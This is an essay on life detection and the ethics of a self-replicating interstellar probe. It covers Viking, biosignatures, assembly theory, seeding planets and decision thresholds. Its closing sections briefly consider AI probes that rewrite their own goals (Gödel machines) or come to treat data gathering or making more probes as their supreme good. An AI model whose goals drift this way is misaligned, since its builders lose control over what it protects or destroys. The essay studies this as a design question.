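Chemistry is still the better explanation of the Viking results, because spacecraft have found perchlorate on Mars and nobody has confirmed any microbes there. But neither Viking lander tested the soil at its site for perchlorate, and the Curiosity rover has found some soils with too little to detect. In National Geographic's *Here’s where NASA is looking for alien life in our solar system*, the astrobiologist Sean McMahon said Viking was "liable to both false positives and false negatives", meaning it could report life where there was none or miss life that was there.

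### What the tests on Earth had missed

A probe in perfect working order would have reported life on Mars if its builders had used only the labelled-release criteria. If they had also required organic molecules, it would have reported no life and started digging.

The heating control relied on the assumption that a reaction is probably biological if three hours at 160 °C stops it. That was reasonable on Earth, where even desert soils usually contain many orders of magnitude less perchlorate than Phoenix found on Mars. The carbon-assimilation team had analysed sterilised Earth soils more than 80 times without a false positive. If those soils were a fair sample, the team could be 95 per cent confident that the false positive rate was below 4 per cent. But the tests could not show how often the experiment would give false positives in soil rich in perchlorate, because the Earth soils contained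 so little of it.

Soil from Chile's Atacama Desert was about 13 per cent nitrate, an oxidant that partly burned the organic matter in the carbon-assimilation tests. The Viking scientists considered whether nitrate might have done the same on Mars, but according to Benner and colleagues, nobody seems to have thought of perchlorate, another oxidant.

Another mission supplied the missing fact 32 years later. A probe that spends centuries at each star could analyse the soil fully itself, make a sterile mixture with the same ingredients and see whether the mixture also gave off gas. This would be more useful than repeating the original experiment with a more sensitive detector.

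### Looking for gases that should have disappeared

In 1965 the British scientist James Lovelock proposed looking for life in ways that do not depend on what it eats. Left alone, the gases in an atmosphere react until no further change is possible, a state called chemical equilibrium. Living things can keep an atmosphere out of equilibrium by constantly adding gases that would otherwise disappear.

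Earth's air contains both oxygen and methane, which react together, so methane lasts only about ten years. The atmosphere holds roughly 5 billion tonnes of it, so something must supply about 500 million tonnes a year. Most of this comes from living things or their remains. The air on Mars is nearly all carbon dioxide and much closer to chemical equilibrium, which Lovelock took as a sign that the planet was lifeless.

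A probe could measure a planet's atmosphere from a distance, before it touched anything. The hard part is working out how much of each gas the planet would produce without life. Hot rock can make methane, and sunlight splits carbon dioxide on Mars into carbon monoxide and oxygen, which keeps the air slightly out of chemical equilibrium without any life. Microbes that ate carbon monoxide would bring the air closer to equilibrium. Life sealed under thick ice might not affect the atmosphere.

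Several recent claims depend on this kind of calculation. *Molecular assembly as a universal biosignature measurable by mass spectrometry* (Rutter, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) discusses methane on Mars, phosphine on Venus and dimethyl sulfide on K2-18b, a planet more than 100 light years away. On Earth, dimethyl sulfide comes mostly from marine life, but scientists have also found it in comet dust and made it in laboratories without life. The evidence that K2-18b has any is inconclusive. *Surveys of the scientific community on possible detection of extraterrestrial life* (Vickers, Cowie and colleagues) reports that astrobiologists were more persuaded by a 2025 announcement about a rock on Mars than by the one about K2-18b.

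*Searching for Life-As-We-Don't-Know-It* (2026) warns that scientists are finding non-living sources of these gases faster than they are finding new ways to detect life on distant planets. A probe would have the same problem if it relied on a list of non-living sources that its builders wrote before launch.

### Counting the steps needed to build a molecule

Another criterion comes from assembly theory, developed by the chemist Leroy Cronin, the physicist Sara Walker and their colleagues. The theory measures an object's complexity by its assembly index, the smallest number of joins needed to build it from basic parts when anything already built can be used again. If the parts are letters, ABABABAB needs only three joins, because A and B make AB, two of those make ABAB, and two of those make the whole string. A string of eight different letters needs seven. An object with N parts has an index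 between log₂N and N − 1.

For molecules, the parts are chemical bonds, ignoring those to hydrogen. *Metrology of Complexity and Implications for the Study of the Emergence of Life* (2026) gives an index of 7 for asparagine and 12 for tryptophan, both amino acids, and 21 for ATP, which cells use to carry energy.

Chance might produce one complicated molecule, but it is very unlikely to keep producing the same one. The proposed sign of life is therefore a molecule with an assembly index above about 15, found in more than 10,000 identical copies. Marshall, Mathis and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry*, simulated random construction and estimated that chance would produce a particular molecule with an index of 15 to 20 about once in 10²³ molecules.

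Researchers can also estimate the index without knowing a molecule's structure. A mass spectrometer can break up a molecule and weigh the fragments, and complicated molecules tend to produce more kinds of fragment. In tests on more than 100 known molecules, the number of fragment peaks correlated with the index at 0.89.

Marshall and colleagues then applied the method to mixtures. Their biological samples included bacteria, yeast, seawater, beer and whisky. For comparison, they tested minerals, coal, burned yeast and chemical mixtures made without life. They also tested several samples without knowing where they came from, including a meteorite and biological material about 14 million years old. Only samples produced by living things gave an index above about 15, but some of these samples, including a bay sediment and some of the whisky, did not reach it.

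In *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions*, Hazen, Burns and colleagues (2024) looked for exceptions among minerals. Some minerals contain large clusters of atoms that probably form in water before the crystal grows, so Hazen and colleagues treated the clusters as molecules. They calculated the molecular assembly index in two ways, because Marshall and colleagues had used a simpler method that often overestimates it.

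| Mineral containing the cluster | Index by the 2021 method | Index by the exact method |
|---|---|---|
| Tourmaline (fluor-uvite) | 14 | 11 |
| Vanarsite | 16 | 11 |
| Paddlewheelite | 17 | 13 |
| Ewingite | 20 | 18 |
| Ilmajokite | 21 | 18 |

Hazen and colleagues suggest that a threshold of 15 by the 2021 method corresponds to 13 or 14 by the exact one. The ewingite and ilmajokite clusters exceed the threshold either way, although no organism made them.

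Proponents of assembly theory replied in *Experimentally measured assembly indices are required to determine the threshold for life* (2024) that their threshold rested on measurements, while Hazen and colleagues had only calculated theirs. Asking for measurements is fair, since nobody can infer from a crystal's structure alone how many identical clusters were floating in the water. The proponents also described their earlier finding as one about organic molecules, but Marshall and colleagues had said that the method would work for living things "irrespective of their elemental composition". If each kind of chemistry needs its own threshold, the builders can measure the one for carbon compounds at home, but the probe would have to work out the others for itself.

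Proponents still used the threshold in 2026. *Assembly Spaces* restates it, and Rutter and colleagues rely on it without answering the mineral examples. They trained a machine-learning model to estimate the index from the simpler measurements planned for some missions. The model tends to underestimate high indices, which makes false positives less likely. In simulated tests, its error nearly doubled when the instrument used a different energy. A line of probes whose instruments changed over the generations would therefore have to recalibrate the model as well as the instruments.

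The evidence so far supports treating a high index in carbon compounds as a sign of life or technology. The minerals remain an unresolved objection to using one threshold for everything. The index also cannot show whether the organism that made a molecule is still alive.

The threshold suits scientists who would rather miss some life than announce a discovery by mistake. For a probe choosing where to mine, a false negative is worse than a false positive. If it mined everything that scored below 15, it would dig up the bay sediment. Lowering the threshold to 12 would catch more living things, but by the 2021 method it would also count clusters from tourmaline, a common mineral, as signs of life.

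*Enhancing Mars Life Explorer (MLE) with True Agnostic Life Detection Capabilities* (2025) concludes from the Viking missions that failing to detect life with limited methods does not show that life is absent. Stoker gives the recent example of scientists who found that the instruments on current Mars missions are not sensitive enough to identify traces of life in samples from a Chilean desert. In an essay for Centauri Dreams, the former US diplomat Michaud warned that a probe's report of no life could clear the way for a colonising mission. Builders could reduce this risk by having the probe report which kinds of life its instruments would have detected, and at what concentration.

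### Recognising technology and minds

A technosignature is a sign of technology, such as a radio signal, an artificial chemical in the air or a structure around a star. In *The Search for Technosignatures*, Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) suggest that technosignatures may be easier to detect and less ambiguous than signs of microbes. They may also outlast the civilisation that made them, but on a planet like Earth, erosion and moving continents would probably destroy artefacts within about four million years.

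A probe that searched only for known technologies would miss unfamiliar ones, just as Bracewell's radio test would have missed everyone on Earth in 1800. Vidal and colleagues therefore recommend anomaly detection, a search for anything that natural processes do not seem to explain. This covers technologies nobody has imagined, but it also picks up instrument errors and undiscovered natural processes. A von Neumann probe would also need records of where related probes had been, so that it did not mistake their old mines for another civilisation's.

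Technology is only indirect evidence of a mind. Michaud asks whether a probe would recognise a society that sends no signals and does not pollute its air. One of his readers recalled a science fiction story in which a rocket crew on Mars sees no towns or smoke, assumes the inhabitants are uncivilised and shoots them. Chemistry would not reveal intelligence either, because an octopus and a clam are made of much the same molecules. A probe would have to watch what the animals did, perhaps for years, and its builders would have to say which behaviour mattered.

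### Deciding what deserves a closer look

A probe that could send 1,000 bits a second would take about 37,000 years to transmit a map of a planet the size of Mars, with eight bits for every square metre. During the 500 years it spends building copies, it could send little more than 1 per cent of the map, so it needs a rule for choosing what to examine and what to report.

Builders could program a probe to look for surprises. If its model gives an observation a probability of p, the surprise is −log₂p bits. An observation with a probability of 1 scores 0, one with a probability of 1/2 scores 1, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 scores 10. This rule would direct the probe to places where its model fails, which is where an unfamiliar form of life might turn up.

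Pure noise can trap a machine that seeks out what it cannot predict. If a radio receiver picks up static that is equally likely to be high or low at each moment, every reading carries 1 bit of surprise, however long the machine studies the signal. A probe that had already learned to predict everything else would listen to static for ever. Yuri Burda and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2018 with a learning program that was rewarded for finding things it could not predict. They put a television in a virtual maze and let the program change the channel at random, which greatly slowed its progress towards the goal.

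In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvements in prediction instead. One simple version is

learning progress = E₁ − E₂

where E₁ is the average prediction error over an earlier period and E₂ is the average over a recent period of the same length. The numbers below are invented to show how the rule works.

| What the probe studies | Earlier error (%) | Recent error (%) | Learning progress (percentage points) |
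|---|---|---|---|
| Orbit of a familiar moon | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Radio static | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Chemistry of a hot spring | 40 | 25 | 15 |

A probe seeking large errors would choose the static, while one seeking learning progress would choose the hot spring until it stopped learning there. The second probe would need enough observations to tell progress from luck. With 100 readings of static in each period, the measured progress would typically be about 7 points above or below zero by chance. With 10,000 readings, this would fall to about 0.7 points.

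A probe guided by learning progress would overlook things that are too hard for it to learn. An encrypted message looks like static to anyone without the key, so the probe would make no progress with it and move on. An animal's calls might seem equally random until the probe had studied the animal's behaviour. The builders could reserve some of the probe's time for returning to old puzzles, since it might make progress once it had a better model.

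Neither rule directs the probe to the places where a mistake would do the most harm. It might learn more from a gas giant's storms than from a dull-looking moon, but studying the storms won't show whether the moon is safe to mine. Before digging, the probe should prioritise observations that could change its decision, especially those that digging would make impossible. *Astrobiology and the Transformation of Scientific Epistemology* (2026) suggests that Viking may have been the only chance to study pristine Martian samples, because later missions could carry microbes from Earth.

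### Forming a new hypothesis

Finding something puzzling is only useful if the probe can come up with an explanation. NASA's 1980 summer study, which also designed the self-copying lunar factory, discussed this in its chapter on space exploration. The chapter proposed that an exploring machine would need three kinds of inference:

- Analytic inference uses existing knowledge to identify, explain or predict what the machine observes.
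- Inductive inference finds general patterns in a set of observations.
- Abductive inference produces new hypotheses, including new concepts and scientific laws.

Viking's results show how analytic, inductive and abductive inference differ. Identifying chloromethane by comparing its measurements with those of known chemicals requires analytic inference. Concluding from several samples that strong heating stops the labelled-release reaction requires inductive inference. Scientists used abduction in 1976 when they proposed that an unknown chemical in the soil had destroyed the organic molecules. They did not guess which chemical it was, or that Viking's own oven had set off the reaction that destroyed the molecules.

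The NASA study described abduction as the least developed of the three kinds of inference in the AI of its time, and the most important for exploring unfamiliar worlds. AI has improved much since then, but a new hypothesis still needs testing. The probe could hypothesise that a living reef was an unusual mineral, find that this fitted all the data so far, and start mining. It should therefore keep several explanations and look for an experiment for which they imply different results. For the gas on Mars, it could test the soil for hypochlorite or search for cells.

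### What to send home

A probe could save transmission time by sending only what its builders' model of the place failed to predict. The builders could reconstruct the rest with the same model. But noise is also a problem for this method, because random readings cannot be compressed. A complete record of static would take as much time to send as an equally long record of something new. The probe could instead send a short statistical description of the static and keep the original readings in case somebody later found a pattern in them.

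The probe should also send its measurements along with its interpretation of them. If the Viking team had reported only "contamination from Earth", later chemists would have had no chloromethane readings to reinterpret. A list of every chemical, with its concentration and the temperature at which it appeared, takes much less data to send than a map.

Records of the instrument's condition matter too. Viking 2's radiation counter had a slow leak, and the team corrected its carbon-assimilation results for it. Two of that lander's three usable runs showed no significant signal, possibly because some of the radioactive gas had escaped. Spacek and colleagues could not check this because the published accounts do not give the size of the corrections or the formula behind them. They are now trying to obtain the original data from archives on Earth. If a probe sent only its corrected results and then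 lost the originals, nobody could repeat the calculation.

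## Deciding whether to interfere

A von Neumann probe has to decide for itself what to do with a living world, because it needs ore and fuel to make its copies, whereas a spacecraft that only took pictures could leave that decision to others. A design like Freitas's would leave a huge pit on whichever moon it chose.

Even landing can do harm, because a probe may carry microbes. *DNA Damage Protection for Enhanced Bacterial Survival Under Simulated Low Earth Orbit* notes that nobody has managed to build a spacecraft free of them. NASA burned up its Cassini orbiter in Saturn's atmosphere to keep it from eventually crashing into Enceladus, a moon that may be habitable. A probe built at another star would carry few microbes from home, but it might carry some from the last place that the probe that built it had mined.

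Space agencies follow contamination rules set by COSPAR, the international Committee on Space Research. According to *Space Research Ethics*, these rules mainly protect research on extraterrestrial life and are not a full ethical evaluation. They offer little guidance on whether a probe may dig up a moon that no scientist will ever study.

A probe can also change a planet just by being seen. Michaud points out that inhabitants who noticed one would learn that somebody could travel between the stars, and might suspect that it was one of many, which would be true of a von Neumann probe.

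### What each policy leaves the probe to judge

The builders could forbid the probe to touch any system that contains life. The probe would then need to detect the life before it stopped, because a probe like Freitas's uses its last fuel to enter orbit. If it found microbes a year later, it could obey the rule only by staying idle until it broke down. The builders could send fast scouts ahead, or give the probe enough fuel to leave again, but fuel already made up about 94 per cent of the mass of Freitas's design. They would also have to decide how much life puts a system off limits. If a few frozen spores in one comet are enough, and such spores are common, the probes may find nowhere to build.

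A less restrictive policy would let the probe mine lifeless bodies even in an inhabited system. It would have to judge whether an asteroid is lifeless and whether mining it could affect the inhabited planet, for instance by sending debris towards the planet. The inhabitants might want the asteroid themselves one day, but mining it would barely reduce their supply of ore. The 60 billion tonnes that Freitas's factory processes is about a forty-millionth of the mass of our own asteroid belt.

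Some philosophers think that lifeless places deserve respect too. Sivula (2022), in *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia*, quotes Holmes Rolston's view that Jupiter has a "site integrity" that people should value. Against this, Sivula cites a thought experiment by Charles Cockell, who expects that most people, if forced to destroy either a living planet or a lifeless one, would destroy the lifeless one. They probably would, but this shows only that they value life more than rock. Persson's *Ethics for an uninhabited planet*, which is about Mars, suggests using part of a lifeless planet and leaving the rest untouched. This compromise would be easy for a probe that needs only one pit.

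If the probe finds a civilisation, it could make contact. Michaud reports that Stephen Dole and Isaac Asimov advised explorers to study the inhabitants at length, then either contact them openly or leave without a trace. A probe that has already started mining can't leave without a trace. Contact would at least let the inhabitants correct the probe's mistakes, for example by explaining that the dull-looking moon is a burial ground. But the probe couldn't get their permission beforehand, because asking would itself be contact. It would also have to recognise that there was somebody to talk to, and then decide who could speak for the planet.

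The builders might also want their probes to bring life to barren worlds, which scientists call directed panspermia. Seeding a planet requires more confidence than mining it, because a probe can stop digging but can't collect microbes that have spread across the planet.

### The Genesis proposal

*Developing Ecospheres on Transiently Habitable Planets* (Gros, 2016) describes a mission to do this, called the Genesis project. The craft would have to decide on its own whether to interfere with a planet, though it is not a von Neumann probe because it does not copy itself.

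The targets are planets that don't stay habitable long enough to develop complex life, typically a few hundred million to two billion years. On Earth, modern bacteria took about a billion years to develop, and eukaryotic cells, the more complex kind found in all animals and plants, took roughly another billion. Gros would give such a planet a head start of three or four billion years. The craft would carry a library of genomes and a gene laboratory, make microbes suited to the planet and drop them from orbit in tiny capsules, perhaps over several centuries.

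The craft would first examine the planet, and would not seed it if it detected higher life forms from orbit. Gros leaves this decision to the AI on board. Astronomers on Earth cannot confirm from a distance that a planet is uninhabited, and if the craft asked for instructions, some institution would have to survive for thousands of years to answer. Given humanity's political history, Gros would rather not depend on that. He concedes that relying on the AI "may seem an imprudent strategy nowadays", but thinks it may not in a few decades.

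Gros rules out planets with multicellular life because he wants to help life where it has not established itself, and because Earth microbes could devastate the life already on such planets. Animals and plants have immune systems that recognise certain products of microbes. He presumes that such defences evolve only against existing threats, so native animals might not recognise microbes from Earth. In that case, the planet would at best suffer something like one of Earth's mass extinctions and take one to ten million years to recover, and at worst be left with only microbes. Earth microbes might be unable to digest alien tissue, which would make the danger smaller than he fears, but a probe could not safely assume this.

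Planets with only native microbes are harder to decide about. Gros admits that seeding them could destroy much of the native life and flagrantly violate current ideas of planetary protection. But if the planet will soon become uninhabitable, its microbes may never develop further, while more advanced ones from Earth might. In 2016 he left open which consideration should prevail.

In *Why planetary and exoplanetary protection differ*, Gros (2019) adopts a stricter criterion. The craft should abort if it can detect any life from orbit, and if flyby probes find complex life on one planet, the whole system should be off limits. A Genesis craft reaching Earth two billion years ago would have found no animals or plants, so the 2016 criterion would not have stopped it from seeding the planet. The 2019 criterion might have, because microbes had already put oxygen into the air.

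Gros still sees a case for replacing simple life. People feel no guilt about killing billions of bacteria when they brush their teeth, though they might care about what microbes on another planet could become. If the galaxy has billions of microbial planets, he argues, seeding a selected few would leave the rest free to evolve. That argument is reasonable for a handful of Genesis craft, but it fails for self-copying probes, because they would seed every microbial planet they reached.

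The two papers also differ on oxygen. In 2016 Gros would have left a planet with plenty of oxygen alone, because it would probably develop complex life by itself. By 2019 he thought that some oxygen-rich planets might be the best targets. Small red stars are much brighter when young, in some cases for several hundred million years. Planets that will later have mild temperatures are then so hot that water vapour rises high into their atmospheres. Ultraviolet light splits the vapour, the hydrogen escapes into space, and most of the oxygen stays. For planets around the star Trappist-1, one estimate puts the pressure of the oxygen produced at 350 to 490 times that of Earth's whole atmosphere, although molten rock may absorb much of it.

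A thick oxygen atmosphere could prevent life from starting, because making the main ingredients of a cell takes about 13 times as much energy when oxygen is present. Such a planet might be sterile yet suitable for microbes that evolved elsewhere. Gros says that this needs much more research, and life could also have reached the planet on a meteorite from a neighbouring planet. If a probe found a thick oxygen atmosphere on a planet orbiting a red star, the same measurements would lead it to leave the planet alone under Gros's 2016 reasoning and perhaps to seed it under his 2019 reasoning.

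Christopher McKay, Paul Davies and Simon Worden considered seeding other systems with comets that carry microbes. Centauri Dreams' *The Ethics of Directed Panspermia* (2022) gives their list of what could go wrong:

- The planet might have so little life that nobody notices it before the new microbes wipe it out.
- It might have abundant life whose signs are unfamiliar.
- The comet might seed a barren planet and then contaminate an inhabited one.
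- Earth microbes might never attack the native life but still starve it by taking its resources.

They mention a kill switch that would destroy the microbes if the planet turned out to be inhabited. This has the same weakness as a cap on the number of probes, because any microbe whose switch fails will outlive the others and multiply. They also suggest seeding the disc of gas and dust around a young star before its planets have formed. There would be no native life to harm, but the microbes might prevent any from starting.

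Another objection applies even if the planet is certainly dead. Seeding it could eventually produce animals that suffer. Sivula gives the example of trout, which lay between 200 and 6,000 eggs in a season, of which only a handful become adults. If most of the young that can feel anything starve or get eaten, members of such a species may together experience far more suffering than happiness. Nobody knows whether this is true of wild animals in general, or whether evolution on a seeded planet would take a similar course.

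In *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, Sandberg contrasts two views on bringing life to a dead planet. Biocentrists value life itself, so they have reason to do it. Welfarists care about how living things feel, and may prefer a dead planet to what he calls a "suffering machine".

Sandberg and his co-author Asher Soryl lean towards different sides of this dispute, but they both propose a moratorium on developing the technology until there is a clear strategy for using it without risking astronomical suffering (*To seed or not to seed*, Soryl and Sandberg 2025). Sivula, who thinks seeding could do enormous good if life is rare, also recommends holding off.

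### How sure the probe has to be

Gros accepts that a probe could easily miss very sparse life, and says that missions would need rules about how confident to be before seeding. Persson (2014), in *What Does It Take to Establish that a World Is Uninhabited*, looked through every volume of four journals on astrobiology and space and found no attempt to specify such criteria. No number of failed searches can prove that a world has no life, so someone has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. Persson argues that the acceptable amount depends on what will happen next. A scientist can postpone judgment until the next mission, but a mining company needs an answer, and a wrong one could do serious harm.

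Suppose that using a dead world does 1 unit of good and that wrongly disturbing a living one does 1,000 units of harm. If the chance of life is p, the expected value of going ahead is

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 1,000

This is positive only when p is below 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1 per cent.

Suppose that 10 per cent of worlds like this one have life, and that the probe's test is right 95 per cent of the time, whether or not there is life. Out of 100,000 such worlds, 10,000 have life, and the test misses 500 of them. It correctly gives a negative result for 85,500 of the 90,000 lifeless ones. So 500 of the 86,000 worlds that test negative, or 0.58 per cent, have life, and the probe should not go ahead.

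A second test, equally accurate and independent of the first, would miss 25 of those 500 living worlds and clear 81,225 of the dead ones. The chance of life after two negative results is 25 in 81,250, or 0.03 per cent, and the probe may start work.

But suppose that both tests assume life needs liquid water, as it does on Earth, and that 400 of the 10,000 living worlds have life that does not need it. The first test misses those 400 and another 100, so it still detects life on 95 per cent of living worlds. The second test misses the same 400, plus about one of the other 100. After two negatives, the chance of life is now 0.49 per cent, almost five times the limit.

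A third test of the same kind would raise the chance slightly, to 0.52 per cent. Each test gives a false positive on some of the dead worlds, which removes them from the group that has only tested negative, while all 400 worlds with unfamiliar life stay in that group.

Persson makes the same point without numbers. Looking a hundred times in one place with one instrument adds very little, so confidence depends on the diversity and quality of the observations as well as their number. For instance, the three Viking biology experiments would all have missed dormant organisms.

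A less accurate test can be more useful if it fails for different reasons. If the second test were right only 90 per cent of the time but its errors were independent of the first test's, two negatives would leave a 0.065 per cent chance of life, which is low enough. But it is hard to know that the errors are independent. With two tests of 95 per cent accuracy, the probe stays within the limit only if no more than about 60 of the 10,000 living worlds have life that both tests are bound to miss. The builders cannot measure that number at home, because they have no examples of such life.

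Whether the tests share a blind spot matters more than the exact figure for harm. If disturbing a living world were a million times as bad as using a dead one is good, rather than a thousand times, the probe would need four independent negative results instead of two. If the tests shared a blind spot like the one above, no number of negative results would be enough.

If the probe can get nearly the same ore from another asteroid, the figure for the good should include only the difference in value between the two. When that difference is a hundredth of a unit, the highest acceptable chance of life falls from 0.1 per cent to 0.001 per cent. A probe with many asteroids to choose from should therefore leave a doubtful one alone at a much lower chance of life than a probe with only one.

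Small risks also add up across the galaxy. If each of a hundred billion stars had one world like this, and the two tests were independent, the probes would use about 81 billion dead worlds and disturb 25 million living ones. Under the rule, this counts as a success because 81 billion units of good exceed 25 billion units of harm. Persson would reject that comparison because he thinks the benefits of exploitation cannot outweigh the duty to protect life. Yet he accepts that anyone who wants to use another world has to stop testing at some point. Builders would need eight independent tests to expect fewer than one disturbed living world in the whole galaxy.

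### Whether doing nothing is safe

Given these numbers, the builders might tell the probe to do nothing when in doubt. That is good advice for seeding, which can be done later but cannot be undone. A planet that stays habitable for 300 million years will lose only about 0.003 per cent of that time if the probe spends another 10,000 years testing it.

Delay reduces the number of galaxies that can ever be reached. According to Centauri Dreams, Soryl and Sandberg estimate that the expansion of the universe puts three more galaxies, containing about a billion potentially habitable planets, out of reach each year. But billions of galaxies remain within reach, so a delay of a thousand years would lose only a tiny share of them.

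Sivula's more pressing reason for haste is that humanity may destroy itself before it seeds anything. He cites Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance that this happens within the next century. That might be a reason to launch early, but a probe that has arrived can keep testing after its builders are gone.

Doing nothing is much harder to defend when the chance to help will disappear. Suppose the planet from the earlier example, which an asteroid is due to strike in 300 years, has animals and a few villages. One of the probe's mining craft could push the asteroid aside. If the probe leaves everything alone, the villagers' descendants will die, and no later decision can bring them back.

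A defender of non-interference could reply that the probe did not send the asteroid, and that failing to save people is not as bad as killing them. That may be true, but failing to save people can still be very bad when saving them would take almost no effort.

A more convincing argument is that the probe cannot foresee what its help would lead to. The asteroid that struck Earth 66 million years ago wiped out most of the dinosaurs and made room for mammals to spread. A probe that deflected it would have saved a vast number of animals, but humans would probably never have existed. However, if unforeseeable consequences were a good enough reason to let an asteroid hit, they would also be a reason never to prevent disasters on Earth, since preventing those has unforeseeable consequences too.

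Suffering in nature is a harder case. The philosopher David Pearce has suggested "cosmic rescue missions" to relieve the suffering of animals on other planets, though the idea has, according to his website, HedWeb, "a distinct air of science fiction". Pushing an asteroid aside is a single act that leaves the planet as it was. To stop animals from starving or eating one another, a probe would have to manage their food, diseases and birth rates indefinitely. It would also have to know which of them could suffer, although their bodies and behaviour might be unlike anything its builders had studied.

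Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, wants to reduce suffering but doubts that rescue missions to other planets would do so overall. Nobody has found any extraterrestrial animals, and most life elsewhere may resemble bacteria or plants. Environmentalists would probably want people to leave alien habitats alone, and others might not want to pay for a rescue. He also argues that capsules that spread life are easier to send than machines that improve it, so a civilisation able to do both might well create more suffering than it relieved. These doubts are a good reason not to launch probes in the hope that they will rescue life along the way, but a much weaker reason for a probe that has already arrived to ignore an asteroid that threatens life there.

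Häyry (2026) argues in *Out There No One Has a Right to Die* that people should stay away altogether, partly because any life they met would be hostile, vulnerable or both. Most of his argument concerns the settlers' descendants, who could not consent to the dangers of living there, so that part does not apply to machines. The point about vulnerable life does apply, and builders who found it decisive would not launch. That would protect every living world from their probes, but it would leave the villagers with nobody to deflect the asteroid.

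A probe that is allowed to rescue living worlds still has to decide which worlds are living, but it can be much less sure before it acts. Suppose that saving a living moon from an asteroid does 1,000 units of good and that a wasted rescue loses 1 unit. The probe should then deflect the asteroid whenever the chance of life is above about 0.1 per cent, which was also the upper limit for mining. If a moon still had a 0.49 per cent chance of life after two negative tests, the probe should therefore save it from an asteroid and not mine it.

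## Sending a method of judgement instead of a fixed rule

A probe can weigh a moon's ore against its chance of life only if somebody has decided what counts as life and how bad it would be to destroy it. The builders cannot decide this in advance for every kind of thing their probes will find. They could instead send a method for judging whatever the probes come across, such as a strange chemical sea.

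Any method of judgement sent with a probe has a part the builders fix at launch and a part the probe works out on arrival. The fixed part includes a standard for telling a good verdict from a bad one. If nobody has examined that standard, the probe may still apply a bad criterion, which will be harder to spot than one in a written list.

### A probe that rewrites itself

Andreas Hein and Stephen Baxter describe four types of intelligent probe in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*. An Explorer carries out a mission that people at home planned for a star system they had already studied. A Philosopher draws up its own research programme, forms hypotheses and tests them. A Founder builds habitats and may raise human settlers, and an Ambassador deals with other civilisations. Hein and Baxter class self-copying probes as Philosophers.

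The Explorer is the probe with a fixed rule. Hein and Baxter assume that its performance falls close to zero wherever its surroundings do not resemble its training data. That is too pessimistic about navigation, since gravity is the same everywhere. But it may understate the risk of bad verdicts, because an Explorer that meets an unfamiliar reef could reach a wrong verdict and start digging, which would be worse than reaching no verdict.

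For the Philosopher, they suggest a Gödel machine, a self-improving program designed by Jürgen Schmidhuber. One part acts on the world, and another searches for a proof that a particular change to the program would increase the machine's total expected reward. If the search finds one, the machine makes the change. It can rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher and its goals.

The builders of a Gödel machine fix its first goals and the axioms it reasons from, and the machine works out everything else. It can change its goals, but it uses the old ones to judge any new ones. Suppose its first goal awards one point for every carbon-based organism that survives. It might build a better microscope after proving that doing so would earn more points. It would have no reason to start protecting silicon-based organisms, because its first goal awards no points for them.

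Hein and Baxter leave open how to ensure that a machine able to change its goals would not do harm. One reader of Centauri Dreams' *Future AI* (2019) suggested that the oldest layer of a mind's programming may be the hardest to change or even notice, so an AI descended from data-gathering devices might treat gathering data as the supreme good. In a von Neumann probe, that layer would be about making more probes.

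### What values and minds weigh

The builders do not have to keep their instructions short to save mass. A probe that can mine, manufacture and navigate needs a large technical library anyway. If that library fills an exabyte (a billion gigabytes), a gigabyte of moral instructions makes it only a billionth larger, and a gigabyte can hold about a thousand long books of cases, reasons and disagreements. Because such instructions add so little mass, probes with other aims could also keep up in Hanson's race.

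A mind to interpret those books could weigh much more. Hein and Baxter put the computing power of a human brain at 10²⁰ operations a second and project that a kilogram of hardware will perform 2.5 × 10¹⁵ by 2050. At that rate, matching a brain would take 40 tonnes of hardware. Centauri Dreams reports that they add 100 tons of radiators to shed heat and 100 tons of solar cells. The total of about 240 tonnes is roughly 0.04 per cent of the mass of Freitas's probe without its fuel, but more than half the mass of SEED, the package that starts the copying.

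If computers keep improving at the assumed rate, the payload could shrink to about a kilogram by 2090. Other estimates of the brain's computing power are far lower, which would also make the machine smaller. In any case, a probe that has to redesign itself for local ores already needs a capable mind, and can use the same mind to think about reefs. The main drawbacks are then the time required and the difficulty of making such a computer again in every generation.

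### Acting on what people would want

The best-known method for working out values that nobody has listed comes from Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which is about the first superintelligent AI, not probes. Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this, and knows that Fred wants the diamond, does not help him by giving him box A.

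Yudkowsky extends the idea from one missing fact to everything people have not yet learned or thought through. The AI would predict what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", had become more like the people we wish we were, and had spent longer growing up together. It would act where those wishes agree. He names three things that can go wrong with the prediction:

- Spread is unpredictability. The model might find it equally likely that people would come to treasure an alien reef or to shrug at it.
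- Muddle is self-contradiction. People might regret mining the reef and also regret leaving it alone.
- Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the people it came from. At long distance, they would find it incomprehensible.

The builders would fix the probe's models of people and its definition of "knew more" at launch. On arrival, the probe would add what it had learned about the reef to those models and predict what the people would decide. This could help with cases like the mirrored dog, whose owner would object at once on learning that it couldn't digest anything.

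The models need not include everybody. Yudkowsky suggests that a rough extrapolation might show with 99 per cent confidence that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree on something. By ordinary sampling theory, a random sample of about 2,700 people would give that precision, if the models of them were accurate. At an illustrative terabyte per mind, the models would take up 2.7 petabytes, or about 0.3 per cent of the exabyte library. However, the sample would almost certainly include nobody from a culture of 10,000 people.

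A model detailed enough to predict a person might itself be a person, with interests of its own. Yudkowsky would forbid such models, but worries that the restriction could bias the predictions. If probes consulted 2,700 of these models at each of a hundred billion stars, the builders would need to be very sure that the models felt nothing.

### Whose reflection counts

Yudkowsky would start with everyone alive when the AI begins and let their extrapolated wishes decide whether to include others, such as chimpanzees. He starts with the group as a whole because it could later choose to give each person separate control, while a system that began with separate control might be unable to change its own basic rules.

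He admits that this starting group could turn against some of its members. If 80 per cent of people remained selfish after reflection, they might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. He declines to add a bill of rights to prevent this because he expects he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong.

For a probe, the more serious omission is everyone who is not human. The inhabitants of a distant planet would have no say in what happened to their moon, and their interests would count only as much as the humans in the prediction cared about them. The builders could tell the probe to include any mind it met, but it would then need a criterion for what counts as a mind and a way to extrapolate the wishes of creatures it had just discovered.

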